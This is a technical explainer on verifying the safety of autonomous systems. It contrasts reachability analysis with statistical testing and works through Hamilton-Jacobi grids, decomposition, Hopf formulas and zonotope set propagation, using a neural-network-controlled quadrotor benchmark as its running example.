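# Reachability analysis and statistical testing for autonomous systems: why neither scales on its own

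## Two kinds of safety claim and what each must show

Assuring the safety of an autonomous drone, car or robot means giving reasons to believe, before anyone relies on it, that it will avoid certain states, such as being too close to a person or crashing into the ground. Most engineers do this by simulation and testing. They choose a starting condition and a pattern of wind or traffic, run the system, check the result and repeat. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) describes this as current industrial practice, but notes that nobody can run every scenario, so a record of safe runs gives no formal guarantee about the scenarios left out.

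Two families of methods, reachability analysis and statistical assurance, are meant to show more than that. Reachability analysis, which was adapted to continuous systems from the checking of digital hardware and programs, computes how a whole set of states evolves under the system's equations. The tutorial *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) compares this to exhaustive simulation, with one computation taking the place of infinitely many runs. Statistical assurance uses a finite number of individual runs to draw conclusions about the next one. The two methods lead to different kinds of claims and rest on different premises, so it is misleading to treat statistical assurance as a less demanding substitute for reachability analysis.

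### State, dynamics and closed loop

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, and its *dimension*, $n$, is how many numbers the list has. A crude car model might have $n = 4$: two coordinates on the road, a heading and a speed. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the state changes, usually a differential equation

$$\dot x(t) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)).$$

Here $u$ is the controller's command and $w$ is the *disturbance*, which is anything that acts on the system but that the designer doesn't choose, such as gusts or another driver. A digital controller typically reads the state at fixed intervals, computes a command and holds it until the next reading. The system and its controller together form the *closed loop*. Once the controller is fixed, the initial state $x_0$ and the disturbance $w$ determine a single trajectory, $\xi(t; x_0, w)$.

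Holding the command between updates can change whether a controller meets its specification. ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, and its 2026 round included an inverted pendulum that a small neural network has to bring into a required range of angles. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) records that three tools proved the controller correct. A fourth tool, immrax, cannot model the hold, so it treated the network as acting continuously. In that model the same controller fails, and a simulation from a corner of the start set misses the range. The results don't conflict, because they concern two different closed loops.

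### A quadrotor flown by a neural network

The same competition has a benchmark that makes a good running example: a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose state has twelve entries.

| State variables | Meaning | Allowed start |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2$ | north and east position | anywhere in $[-0.4, 0.4]$ |
| $x_3$ | altitude | anywhere in $[-0.4, 0.4]$ |
| $x_4, x_5, x_6$ | longitudinal, lateral and vertical velocity | anywhere in $[-0.4, 0.4]$ |
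| $x_7, x_8, x_9$ | roll, pitch and yaw angle | 0 |
| $x_{10}, x_{11}, x_{12}$ | roll, pitch and yaw rate | 0 |

A neural network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons each updates three commands every 0.1 seconds. In the equations, one command changes the thrust and the other two twist the drone in roll and pitch. The drone has to bring its altitude into $[0.94, 1.06]$ and keep it there, within a *horizon* (the length of time the claim covers) of $T = 5$ seconds, or 50 updates. (The benchmark's text has "attitude" at this point, evidently a slip.)

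That wording doesn't specify by when the drone must arrive. It can't be immediately, since every starting altitude is at most 0.4. *POLAR* (2021), which describes a verification tool of the same name, has a quadrotor controller of the same shape and checks that the system is in its target set at the 50th step. Under that reading, the claim is that the altitude is between 0.94 and 1.06 at $t = 5$ from every allowed start.

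The benchmark's equations contain no disturbance term, so all the uncertainty is in the initial state. The yaw rate is constant because the drone has equal inertia about its roll and pitch axes and no yaw torque, which makes $\dot x_{12} = 0$. The problem is therefore a little easier than "twelve-state" suggests.

### Where can it go, and which starts lead to danger?

Take a set $X_0$ of allowed starts and a bounded set $W$ of allowed disturbance values. Althoff and colleagues define the *reachable set* at time $t$ as

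$$\mathrm{Reach}_t(X_0) = \{\, \xi(t; x_0, w) : x_0 \in X_0,\ w(s) \in W \text{ for all } s \in [0,t] \,\}.$$

The *reachable tube* over $[0, T]$ is the union of these sets for all times up to $T$. For the quadrotor, $\mathrm{Reach}_5$ is enough to determine whether the drone ends at the right height, but checking whether it could have hit a ceiling on the way up requires the tube.

Both of these run forward in time, from the starting states to the states the system can reach. One can also work backward, from the unsafe states to the starting states that lead to them. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, give the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The target set contains the states in which they are already too close. The *backward reachable set* contains the states from which they can end up too close even if the controlled aircraft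 does its best. They model this as a game between the control and the disturbance, in which the disturbance can respond instantly to the control. Real wind doesn't respond to the control, but a control that keeps the aircraft apart under this assumption also does so in any wind in $W$. They use "set" for trajectories that reach the target exactly at the end of the horizon and "tube" for those that reach it at any time within the horizon. Safety arguments usually need the tube.

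For a fixed controller, the forward and backward computations are equivalent. The forward tube from $X_0$ contains no unsafe states exactly when $X_0$ does not intersect the backward tube of those states. The backward computation is more useful when the controller has not yet been chosen, because it also yields a control that keeps the system safe from every initial state outside the tube.

### The two claims

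Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states. Reachability analysis aims to establish that

$$\xi(t; x_0, w) \notin U \quad \text{for every } x_0 \in X_0,\ \text{every } w \text{ with values in } W,\ \text{and every } t \in [0, T].$$

The set $W$ assigns no probabilities to the disturbances in it, so a rare gust inside $W$ counts as much as a breeze.

The statistical claim needs a probability law $\mu$ over starts and disturbances, the *sampling distribution*. Under $\mu$ the closed loop has a *violation probability*

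$$V = P_{(x_0, w) \sim \mu}\big(\xi(t; x_0, w) \in U \text{ for some } t \le T\big),$$

a fixed number that nobody knows. The testers draw $N$ runs independently from $\mu$ (the usual abbreviation is i.i.d., independent and identically distributed) and compute a bound $\varepsilon$ from what they see. The claim is then

$$P^N(V > \varepsilon) \le \delta,$$

where $P^N$ is the probability over the $N$ test runs. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, who write $\beta$ for $\delta$, describe this as two layers of probability. The bound $\varepsilon$ concerns the next run. The confidence parameter $\delta$ concerns the tests: it limits the chance that the $N$ runs were so unrepresentative that the computed $\varepsilon$ is too low. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the argument tolerates a failure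 in one flight out of a hundred. The one in a million is the chance that the testing misled everyone, and quoting it as the crash rate would be a bad mistake.

In their paper, a "violation" is a new run that ends outside an estimated reachable set. If the estimated set does not overlap $U$, the bound on violations also applies to safety at the end of the run, since any run that ends in $U$ ends outside the estimated set.

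| | Reachability claim | Statistical claim |
|---|---|---|
| In words | No allowed start and disturbance leads to an unsafe state by time $T$ | With confidence $1-\delta$, a run drawn from $\mu$ fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$ |
| In symbols | $\mathrm{Reach}_{[0,T]}(X_0) \cap U = \emptyset$ | $P^N(V > \varepsilon) \le \delta$ |
| Premises | A model that includes everything the real system does; bounded $X_0$ and $W$ | $N$ i.i.d. runs from $\mu$; real use that follows $\mu$ |
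| Effect of one failing run | Refutes the claim | Raises $\varepsilon$ |

ARCH-COMP includes an example of the last row. One tool refuted the claim for a double pendulum with a single simulation that started from the corner of the box where all four state variables take their highest allowed values.

A proof about a model applies to the real drone only if the model covers what the drone does. Althoff and colleagues call the check for this conformance checking, which tests whether the model allows all the recorded behaviours of the real system. A statistical claim does not need a model, because testers can take their runs from the real machine or a black-box simulator, but it does need the distribution $\mu$. In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) begin with the same sets of starts and disturbances as a reachability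 analyst would, then put distributions on them. For a simpler six-state quadrotor, they chose uniform distributions. The ARCH-COMP quadrotor comes with a box of starts but no distribution, so anyone who makes a statistical claim about it has to supply one.

The statistical claim covers only starts drawn from the chosen distribution $\mu$. Suppose the quadrotor fails from every start in one corner of its start box, where each of the six free variables lies in the top tenth of its range, and from no other start. Under a uniform distribution, a start lands in that corner with probability $0.1^6$, or one in a million. The reachability claim is then false, but the statistical claim with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ is true, because the failure probability is a thousandth of $\varepsilon$. If the operator launches from a moving truck that puts every start in that corner, the quadrotor fails every time.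 The bound is still correct, because these starts don't follow $\mu$. The statistical claim therefore doesn't imply the reachability claim, although a true reachability claim does imply that $V = 0$ for every distribution on $X_0$ and $W$.

Some quantities have a credible distribution, while others have only a range. Shmarov and Zuliani's *ProbReach* gives the example of a thrown ball whose launch speed and angle are random. A coefficient $K$ for the speed lost in a bounce lies between 0.5 and 0.9, with no distribution given. The chance that the ball lands beyond 100 metres after one bounce depends on $K$, and by the paper's formula it rises from about 0.15 at one end of the range to about 0.70 at the other. Reporting a single probability would require inventing a distribution for $K$, so the honest summary is the worst value over the range.

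Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop found much the same weaknesses in the two kinds of guarantee. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) says that worst-case guarantees are hard to get because the tools scale badly and need assumptions about the environment. It says that probabilistic guarantees depend on input distributions that may not hold in practice, and that they may miss rare events.

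### Why a loose set raises false alarms

For many kinds of system, no algorithm can decide whether a given state is reachable. Tools therefore usually compute an *overapproximation*, a set $\hat R$ that is guaranteed to contain every reachable state and usually contains others too. If $\hat R$ contains no unsafe states, this proves that the system cannot reach one. A method is *sound* if it reports that a property holds only when it does. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition for network verifiers.

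Suppose the quadrotor's true altitude range at $t = 5$ is $[0.97, 1.03]$, and a tool computes $[0.92, 1.08]$. The computed interval is so loose that it extends past the goal at both ends, so the tool cannot confirm the claim even though the true range lies inside the goal. This is a false alarm. As long as its model is right, a sound method cannot make the opposite error of computing an interval inside the goal when the true range extends outside it.

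A tool should report such a case as undecided. Liu and colleagues warn that a solver may return "violated" only because its overapproximation extends outside the safe region, even though the property holds. The ARCH-COMP tables list results as verified, falsified or unknown, and one tool's result for the quadrotor is unknown even though its simulations look correct. Falsifying a claim requires an actual trajectory that violates it. The developers of CORA, one of the competing tools, also recompute any violating simulation with sets, because ordinary numerical simulation has errors of its own.

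Rounding errors can also undermine soundness. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) gives the example of a floating-point solver that wrongly reports that a solvable system of linear constraints has no solution. If a proof depends on there being no solution, this error produces a false assurance, even if the method is sound in exact arithmetic.

False alarms can also cause problems. Some participants in the NSF workshop worried that designers who overapproximate the worst case will build overly cautious systems, which could end up less safe.

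An *underapproximation*, a set contained in the true reachable set, can instead show that a system is unsafe, because any state it shares with $U$ is reachable. Numerical error aside, simulated runs form an underapproximation made of finitely many trajectories, so testing is good for finding unsafe behavior but cannot by itself show that there is none.

### What "scale" covers

Five quantities make a safety problem large, and they don't burden the two methods equally.

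The best-known obstacle to scaling is dimension. Bansal and colleagues report that the computation needed to find reachable sets on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Shmarov and Zuliani report that the computation their formal method needs grows exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters, while the computation their sampling method needs stays constant.

The time horizon and the number of controller updates also matter. A longer horizon makes each test run longer but has little other effect on the statistics. In a set computation, each update starts from the previous overapproximated set, so overapproximation error can accumulate. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that frequent updates are why most tools fail on a cart-pole benchmark.

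A larger controller also makes reachability analysis harder, because the tool has to bound every hidden neuron at every step, while a tester only has to run the network. The quadrotor's network has 192 hidden neurons, so the tool has to bound 9,600 neuron evaluations over 50 steps. No network in the 2026 competition had more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers.

The controller in this benchmark receives the state itself as a short list of numbers. A drone that steers by camera receives thousands of pixels instead, and a set-based proof would need a model of the image the camera would produce from every state.

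Rare failures are hard to find by sampling. A failure with a probability of one in a million per run has about a one percent chance of appearing in ten thousand runs, but a set computation covers it as readily as a common failure.

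## Computing the reachable set on a grid

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the backward reachable tube of an unsafe set by assigning a number to every state. The number is positive if some control keeps the system safe up to the horizon whatever the disturbance does, and zero or negative if no control can. A solver computes these numbers on a grid over the state space. For systems with three or four state variables, this gives about as complete an answer as a safety engineer can get, but the quadrotor has twelve, and a grid over twelve variables is too large to fit on any computer.

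### From a distance function to a tube

The computation starts from a *target function* $l(x)$, which is zero or negative on the unsafe states and positive everywhere else. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) uses the example of a car that must stay out of a disc of radius $R$ around the origin. The target function is $l(x) = \sqrt{p_x^2 + p_y^2} - R$, the distance from the car's position $(p_x, p_y)$ to the edge of the disc, with a negative sign inside the disc.

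This function only describes the present moment. To cover the horizon, take the smallest value it reaches along a trajectory:

$$J = \min_{\tau \in [t, T]} l(x(\tau)).$$

If $J \le 0$, the trajectory was in the unsafe set at some time. The *value function* $V(x,t)$ is the value of $J$ when the control makes it as large as possible and the disturbance makes it as small as possible. Bansal and colleagues write the disturbance's instant response to the control as a *non-anticipative strategy* $\gamma$, one that cannot depend on future commands:

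$$V(x,t) = \inf_{\gamma} \, \sup_{u(\cdot)} \, J(x, t, u, \gamma[u]).$$

Nobody computes this by trying all the strategies. Over a short time $h$, the smallest distance from now on is either the distance now or the smallest distance from the next state on, so

$$V(x,t) \approx \min\Big\{\, l(x),\ \max_u \min_{w \in W} V\big(x + h f(x,u,w),\, t+h\big) \Big\}.$$

Expanding the second term to first order in $h$ and subtracting $V(x,t)$ from both sides gives the *variational inequality* that $V$ satisfies:

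$$\min\Big\{ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + H(x, \nabla V),\ \ l(x) - V \Big\} = 0, \qquad H(x, p) = \max_u \min_{w \in W} p \cdot f(x,u,w),$$

with $V(x,T) = l(x)$ at the end of the horizon. The solver starts there and steps backward in time. After each step it keeps the smaller of the new and old values at every grid point, so that a state once marked unsafe stays unsafe. At time 0, the tube is the set where $V(x,0) \le 0$.

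A drone under a ceiling, moving only vertically, is simple enough to solve by hand. Let $z$ be its altitude and $v$ its climb rate, and put the ceiling at 2 metres, so that $l = 2 - z$. The controller can command any acceleration between −2 and 2 m/s², and gusts add anything between −0.5 and 0.5. In the worst gust the drone brakes at only 1.5 m/s² and needs $v^2/3$ metres to stop climbing. If the horizon is long enough for it to stop,

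$$V(z, v) = \begin{cases} 2 - z - v^2/3 & \text{if } v > 0, \\ 2 - z & \text{if } v \le 0. \end{cases}$$

For $v > 0$ the gradient is $(-1, -2v/3)$, so the best command is −2 and the worst gust is 0.5. Then $H = -v + (2v/3)(1.5) = 0$, as the inequality requires. A drone at 1.3 metres climbing at 1.5 m/s is 70 centimetres below the ceiling but needs 75 centimetres to stop. It is therefore in the tube, and no command can keep it below the ceiling in the worst gust.

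### What the answer contains

The method covers every gust in $W$ and allows a tube of any shape, including one that is nonconvex, has holes or comes in several pieces. Methods that propagate boxes, zonotopes or Taylor models (the subject of the next section) have to enclose such a tube in a shape of a fixed kind.

At any state, the safe control from a backward computation is the command that attains the maximum in $H$. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, describe the usual way to use it, as a *safety filter*. An ordinary or learned controller flies the drone, and the safe command takes over when $V$ gets close to zero.

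How close $V$ can safely get to zero before the filter intervenes depends on how often the filter acts. Suppose the drone under the ceiling updates its command every 0.1 seconds, like the benchmark quadrotor. At 1.5 m/s, one interval of full upward command in an upward gust lowers $V$ by about 0.43 metres. A filter that waits until $V$ reaches 0.1 metres can therefore act too late, even though any positive value is enough in continuous time.

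Because of the maximum over $u$, the tube describes what the best possible controller can do. A drone that starts outside the tube can still crash if the neural network flying it gives poor commands. Checking the network itself requires replacing $u$ in $f$ with the network's output and dropping the maximum, but the calculation then no longer yields a safe controller.

### Why grids stop at five or six dimensions

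A grid with $k$ points along each of $n$ dimensions has $k^n$ points, so storing a single time slice of $V$ at 8 bytes per value takes $8k^n$ bytes.

| Dimension | 100 points per dimension | 25 points per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 megabytes | 125 kilobytes |
| 4 | 800 megabytes | 3.1 megabytes |
| 5 | 80 gigabytes | 78 megabytes |
| 6 | 8 terabytes | 2 gigabytes |
| 12 | $8 \times 10^{24}$ bytes | $4.8 \times 10^{17}$ bytes |

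The entry for twelve dimensions and 100 points would fill a trillion eight-terabyte disks.

As the grid gets finer, computing time grows faster than the number of points, because the time step has to shrink with the spacing. Weekly and Bayen choose the time step so that nothing crosses more than three quarters of a cell in one step. Halving the spacing in six dimensions therefore requires 64 times as many points and twice as many steps, or 128 times the work.

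Published estimates of the practical limit range from about five to six dimensions. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put it at about five, and Lin and Bansal call systems beyond five practically intractable. A survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, found practical uses of grid methods on systems of at most six dimensions. The six-dimensional cases are slow and coarse. Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022), in *OptimizedDP*, took 24 hours on a desktop processor to solve one with 25 grid points per dimension, or 244 million in all. They regard six dimensions as the limit for a personal computer with 32 gigabytes of memory.

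Graphics processors can now solve small problems very quickly. In 2026, Weekly and Bayen's solver took 0.22 seconds on one workstation card for the largest grid they timed, which has 51 points in each of four dimensions, or 6.8 million cells. A grid with 31 points per dimension takes 16 milliseconds, so a robot could recompute its tube in flight as the wind changes. Rubies-Royo, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2018), in *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability*, reported three days for a different four-dimensional problem, on a grid with about 30 times as many points.

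None of this changes the exponent, as Weekly and Bayen acknowledge: "we only move the constants". At their computing time per cell, a grid with 51 points per dimension would take 11 seconds in five dimensions, about ten minutes in six and some 300,000 years in twelve. The last two estimates are optimistic, since even the six-dimensional grid would need 70 gigabytes in single precision and their card has 20. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) widens the range of tasks that the equations can express but, according to its limitations section, does nothing about the curse of dimensionality.

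A coarser grid is the obvious remedy, but it can make unsafe states appear safe. Suppose a pole 5 centimetres across stands in a room 10 metres wide. With 100 points across the room, the spacing is about 10 centimetres, and the pole can stand midway between two grid points, each about 2.5 centimetres from its surface. Every stored value of $l$ is then positive, and the solver treats the room as empty. With 25 points, the spacing is 42 centimetres, and much larger obstacles can disappear. The grid can also miss the quadrotor's goal, a band of altitudes 12 centimetres wide. If 25 points are spread over 3 metres of altitude, they are 12.5 centimetres apart, so the band may contain no grid point.

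A grid solution converges to the true tube as the spacing goes to zero, but at any given spacing it may be too large in one place and too small in another. It is therefore not an overapproximation in the sense of the previous section.

### Splitting the system

The computation is easiest to reduce when the system can be treated as several smaller systems. Chen and Tomlin treat the case where the state splits into parts that each have their own dynamics, control and disturbance, and where the unsafe set is an intersection of one condition per part. The amount of computation then falls from about $k^n$ to about $k^m$, where $m$ is the dimension of the largest part.

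Chen and Tomlin's main example is a pair of drones that collide if they are within 1 metre of each other in $x$ and in $y$. The algorithm solves each axis separately, without the rule that a state once unsafe stays unsafe. At each time step it takes the larger of the two values, and only then applies the rule to the result. Computing a tube for each axis and intersecting the two would be wrong, because the drones might be close in $x$ after one second and close in $y$ only after three, which is not a collision. Chen and Tomlin compared their answer with about 24 million points on the exact boundary. The largest error was within one grid spacing, and the average was roughly a tenth of that.

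The drones in this test accelerate independently along each axis on command. A real quadrotor violates this condition because it accelerates sideways by tilting, which reduces its lift.

Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016) relax it in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* by letting the parts share state variables and controls, provided that no part's evolution depends on another's private variables. A car at constant speed, with two position coordinates and a heading, splits into ($x$, heading) and ($y$, heading), and both halves share the steering command. They applied the method to quadrotor models with six and ten state variables. With this sharing, the pieces fit together exactly in fewer cases. If the unsafe set is a union of two obstacles, for example, steering left may avoid one and steering right the other, while no single command avoids both.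 Combining the separate answers would then miss unsafe states. Tubes are also harder to reassemble than sets at a fixed time, and with disturbances the result may be only conservative.

The benchmark quadrotor partly passes this test. Its altitude doesn't depend on its horizontal position or heading, and its yaw rate stays at zero. Measuring the climb rate straight up instead of along the drone's own axis removes the horizontal velocities too. This leaves a self-contained system of six variables: altitude, climb rate, roll, pitch, roll rate and pitch rate. A grid with 25 points per dimension is just about feasible for checking whether *some* controller can hold the altitude. But the benchmark concerns a particular neural network, which takes all twelve variables as input and so couples them again.

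Bansal and colleagues also describe an approximate split, which treats some of the states as disturbances. If roll and pitch stay within 0.1 radians, tilting reduces vertical acceleration by at most about 0.12 m/s², even when the rotors push 2 m/s² harder than in hover. Adding this loss to the gusts reduces the six variables to the two in the ceiling example, and a time slice with 100 points per dimension then takes 80 kilobytes. The result is conservative, but someone still has to prove separately that the tilt stays within 0.1 radians.

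### Solving one state at a time

*Hopf-type formulas* avoid the grid by turning the value at a single state into an optimisation problem. In the simplest case the dynamics $f$ depend only on the control and the disturbance, and the target function is convex. The value with time $s$ to go is then

$$V(x) = \max_p \big\{\, p \cdot x - l^*(p) + s\,H(p) \,\big\}, \qquad l^*(p) = \max_y \{\, p \cdot y - l(y) \,\}.$$

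This gives the reachable set at the end of the horizon, not the tube. The unknown $p$ has $n$ entries, so for a twelve-state system the solver searches over twelve numbers instead of computing $10^{24}$ grid values. The search may stop at a local maximum, but this is fairly harmless for a safety argument because every $p$ gives a lower bound on $V$, so a poor one makes the state look less safe than it is.

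A change of coordinates extends the formula to linear dynamics. Lee and Tomlin (2021), in *A Computationally Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Formula for State-Constrained Optimal Control Problems*, report that the best earlier formulas assume linear dynamics, no constraints on the state along the way, and no running cost that depends on the state. Their formula is for problems without an opposing disturbance, and it allows state constraints and nonlinear dynamics. They show that it is efficient when the dynamics are affine in the state (linear plus a constant) and the costs and constraints are convex.

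The quadrotor's equations contain products of velocities and rotation rates, and sines and cosines of its angles, so neither condition holds. One can linearise the equations around hover, but the linear model leaves out the lift lost by tilting. A drone with just enough thrust to hover loses about 0.05 m/s² of lift when it tilts by 0.1 radians, and sinks 2.5 centimetres in a second if nothing corrects it. At 0.5 radians it loses 1.2 m/s² and sinks 60 centimetres, five times the width of the goal band.

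Weekly and Bayen mention methods that restore a conservative guarantee by bounding the linearisation error and treating it as an additional adversary. *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (2026) builds on a Koopman representation, which describes a nonlinear system through functions of its state that evolve linearly. With finitely many such functions, the description is usually approximate, so the safety argument must also account for that error.

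Rubies-Royo and colleagues learn the controller without storing $V$. Their method requires separate limits on each command and *control-affine* dynamics, in which each command and disturbance is multiplied by a function of the state and added to the rest of the equation. The best value of a command is then always one of its two limits, so choosing it is a binary classification. The algorithm works backward from the end of the horizon in short time steps. At each step, it samples states and simulates both options for each command, using the classifiers it has already trained to choose the later commands. It then labels each state with the better option and trains a small neural network on the labels. For a four-dimensional vehicle, this took 30 minutes, compared with the three days for the grid. In two dimensions, the grid was faster, taking 20 seconds compared with ten minutes.

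If there is no disturbance, every state that the method certifies is safe, because any state from which the learned controller succeeds is one from which success is possible. The argument also works if the worst disturbance is known exactly, but it fails if the algorithm has to learn the disturbance too, because a badly learned disturbance is weaker than the worst one. In the paper's flight test, the algorithm had to learn the disturbance. A small quadrotor followed a path around obstacles under a controller trained on a seven-variable model. Without yaw, the model had six variables and split into three pairs that a grid could check, but with yaw the variables were coupled and a grid check was infeasible. The drone stayed well inside the computed error bound, though Rubies-Royo and colleagues note that they had no rigorous guarantee that it would.

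The benchmark quadrotor meets the conditions, since its thrust and torques enter the equations linearly and it has no disturbance. But the guarantee applies to the learned controller, not the benchmark's network. Checking whether a given start is in the certified set also requires simulating from that start. The box of allowed starts contains infinitely many, so simulating them one at a time cannot prove the claim for all of them.

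Neural solvers such as DeepReach approximate $V$ with a network. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions. However, the fitted function does not by itself provide a bound on its error.

### When not to trust a grid result

The first check on a computed tube is whether it touches the edge of the grid, because the solver must fill in values beyond the edge and different software uses different rules to do so. Weekly and Bayen compared their solver with a standard library on a three-dimensional pursuit problem whose target lies well inside the grid, and the two tubes differed by four cells out of about 11,200. On a four-dimensional problem whose tube reaches the edge, their solver's tube was 7.1 to 7.5 percent smaller than the library's. Changing only the library's edge rule shrank its tube by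 5.6 percent. Most of the remaining difference came from the amount of artificial smoothing each solver adds for stability, and with both settings matched, the tubes agreed to within 0.6 percent. If a software default can change a tube by several percent, the tube can't support a claim about states near its boundary. The remedy is to enlarge the grid until it encloses the tube, which takes more memory.

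Grid resolution is another reason to doubt a result. Even on a problem with smooth, simple dynamics, Chen and Tomlin's comparison suggests treating any state within about one grid spacing of the boundary as undecided. If halving the spacing moves the tube by more than this, the coarser result was not yet accurate. An obstacle or goal only a cell or two wide is a reason for doubt even if the refined result looks stable. Readers can't check the resolution unless a report gives the spacing in each dimension. Arithmetic precision matters less. In Weekly and Bayen's tests, single precision changed no cells of the tube in two and three dimensions and at most 0.1 percent of them in four.

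A tube should also never shrink as the horizon gets longer, because a system that can reach danger within two seconds can reach it within three. If it does shrink, the code probably omits the step that keeps the smaller of the new and old values, and so computes only the states from which the system can be in danger at the end of the horizon.

Lin and Bansal's check for neural solutions also works on grid solutions. We simulate the system from states outside the computed tube, using the controller that the solution supplies, and see whether any run enters the unsafe set. One such run shows that the value function and its controller can't be trusted together at the state where the run started. If the problem includes a disturbance, the simulation should use the worst one the solution supplies, because a drone, for example, is much easier to keep safe in calm air than in the worst wind.

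## Propagating sets through the dynamics

Set propagation needs no grid because it stores one set instead of a value for every state. It starts with the set of allowed initial states and moves it forward in short time steps. Each step produces a set containing every state the system can then be in, and together these sets overapproximate the reachable tube. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that such methods can handle more than a billion state variables for linear systems, hundreds for linear systems that switch between modes, and tens for nonlinear systems.

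### Describing a set with a few numbers

The simplest description of a set is a *box*, which is one interval per variable. A box takes $2n$ numbers for $n$ variables and can't represent any relation between them, such as "high only if slow".

A *zonotope* has a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_1, \dots, g_p$, its *generators*:

$$Z = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \alpha_i g_i \;:\; \alpha_i \in [-1, 1] \,\Big\}.$$

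In the plane, two generators make a parallelogram and three make a hexagon. The quadrotor's start box has 64 corners but needs only six generators, one for each free variable. Zonotopes suit this work because the two operations that a linear system needs are exact and take little computation. Multiplying the set by a matrix means multiplying the centre and each generator by that matrix. The *Minkowski sum* of two sets contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other, and computing it means adding the centres and joining the lists of generators. For polytopes stored as lists of faces, Althoff and colleagues estimate that the same sum takes around $2^n$ operations.

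Zonotopes are convex, but a nonlinear system can bend a set into a curved, nonconvex shape. A *polynomial zonotope* can represent such curved sets because it also allows products and powers of the $\alpha_i$. For example, with a single factor, the points $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$ form an arc of a parabola, while any convex set containing that arc must also contain the region between the arc and its chord. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) introduced a compact representation for which every operation has at most polynomial complexity.

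A *Taylor model* is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. For example, for angles between −0.5 and 0.5 radians, $\sin x$ lies in $x - x^3/6 + [-0.00027, 0.00027]$. In reachability analysis, the polynomial gives the current state as a function of the starting state and time, so the model preserves the relationship between starting states and the states they lead to.

### One step of the algorithm

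A pendulum in thick oil is simple enough to work through by hand. Its angle from straight down, $\theta$, is measured in radians and follows $\dot\theta = -\sin\theta$. The angle starts between 0.9 and 1.1, and the time step is 0.1 seconds.

1. Linearise the dynamics at the midpoint, 1.0. With $d = \theta - 1$, the equation becomes $\dot d = -0.841 - 0.540\,d + e$, where $e$ is the error of the straight-line approximation.
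2. Map the set through the linear part. The midpoint moves to 0.918 and the half-width shrinks from 0.1 to 0.0947.
3. Bound the error. Taylor's theorem gives $|e| \le \tfrac12 d^2 \max|\sin\theta|$, but the largest $d$ depends on how far the set moves during the step, which depends on $e$. The tool gets out of this circle by guessing. Suppose $|e| \le 0.02$. Then $\theta$ stays between 0.821 and 1.1, so $|d| \le 0.179$ and $|e|$ is at most about 0.014. That is below the guess, so the guess was valid, and it adds 0.0019 to the half-width.
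4. Simplify the description. In one dimension there is nothing to do. In $n$ dimensions the error bound is a box that can add $n$ new generators at every step, so the tool replaces the least important generators with a box around them.

The computed interval is $[0.821, 1.015]$ and the true one is $[0.824, 1.013]$. To cover the time between steps, the tool also encloses every state the system passes through during the step.

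### The wrapping effect

Repeatedly fitting a simple shape around a set can ruin the result even when every other part of the calculation is exact. For example, the system $\dot x = y$, $\dot y = -x$ rotates the plane about the origin without stretching it. An upright square rotated by an angle $\varphi$ fits into an upright box whose sides are longer by a factor of $\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi$, which is 1.158 for 10 degrees. A tool that stores sets as boxes and rotates them 10 degrees at a time must re-enclose the square 36 times in a full turn, and the sides grow by this factor each time.

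| Turn completed | Side of the computed box | Side of the true square |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 1 |
| 90° (9 steps) | 3.8 | 1 |
| 180° (18 steps) | 14 | 1 |
| 360° (36 steps) | 199 | 1 |

In each row of the table, the true set is again an upright square of side 1, but the box has grown about 200-fold in each direction. Smaller steps make the box grow more per turn. One-degree steps give a factor of about 480 per turn, and the factor approaches $e^{2\pi} \approx 535$ as the step size goes to zero.

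A zonotope avoids this loss because a rotated zonotope is still a zonotope, so it does not need to be re-enclosed. The square has two generators, and each step rotates both by 10 degrees, so after 36 steps they are back where they began.

Disturbances bring back wrapping in a milder form. Each step adds generators for the new disturbance, so the total computing time grows with the square of the number of steps. Capping the number of generators limits the computing time, but each simplification causes wrapping by enclosing part of the set in a looser shape. Althoff and colleagues can guarantee that the error of the computed tube shrinks in proportion to the time step only if there is no cap. With a cap, shorter steps may not reduce the error.

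The tool can avoid this problem when the system is linear with fixed coefficients, because the effects of the start and of each disturbance add up. It can carry the start set and one step's disturbance forward separately and keep a running sum of the results, so the matrix only multiplies sets of fixed size. Computing time then grows linearly with the number of steps, and the tube is no looser than before.

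### A billion variables, one of them uncertain

Mapping a zonotope with $p$ generators takes about $n^2 p$ multiplications. For twelve variables and 600 generators, that is 86,400, compared with the $10^{24}$ values of the twelve-dimensional grid. Polynomial growth still becomes a burden when there are many variables. The solution of $\dot x = Ax$ is $x(t) = e^{At}x(0)$, and for a million variables the matrix $e^{At}$ alone would fill 8 terabytes.

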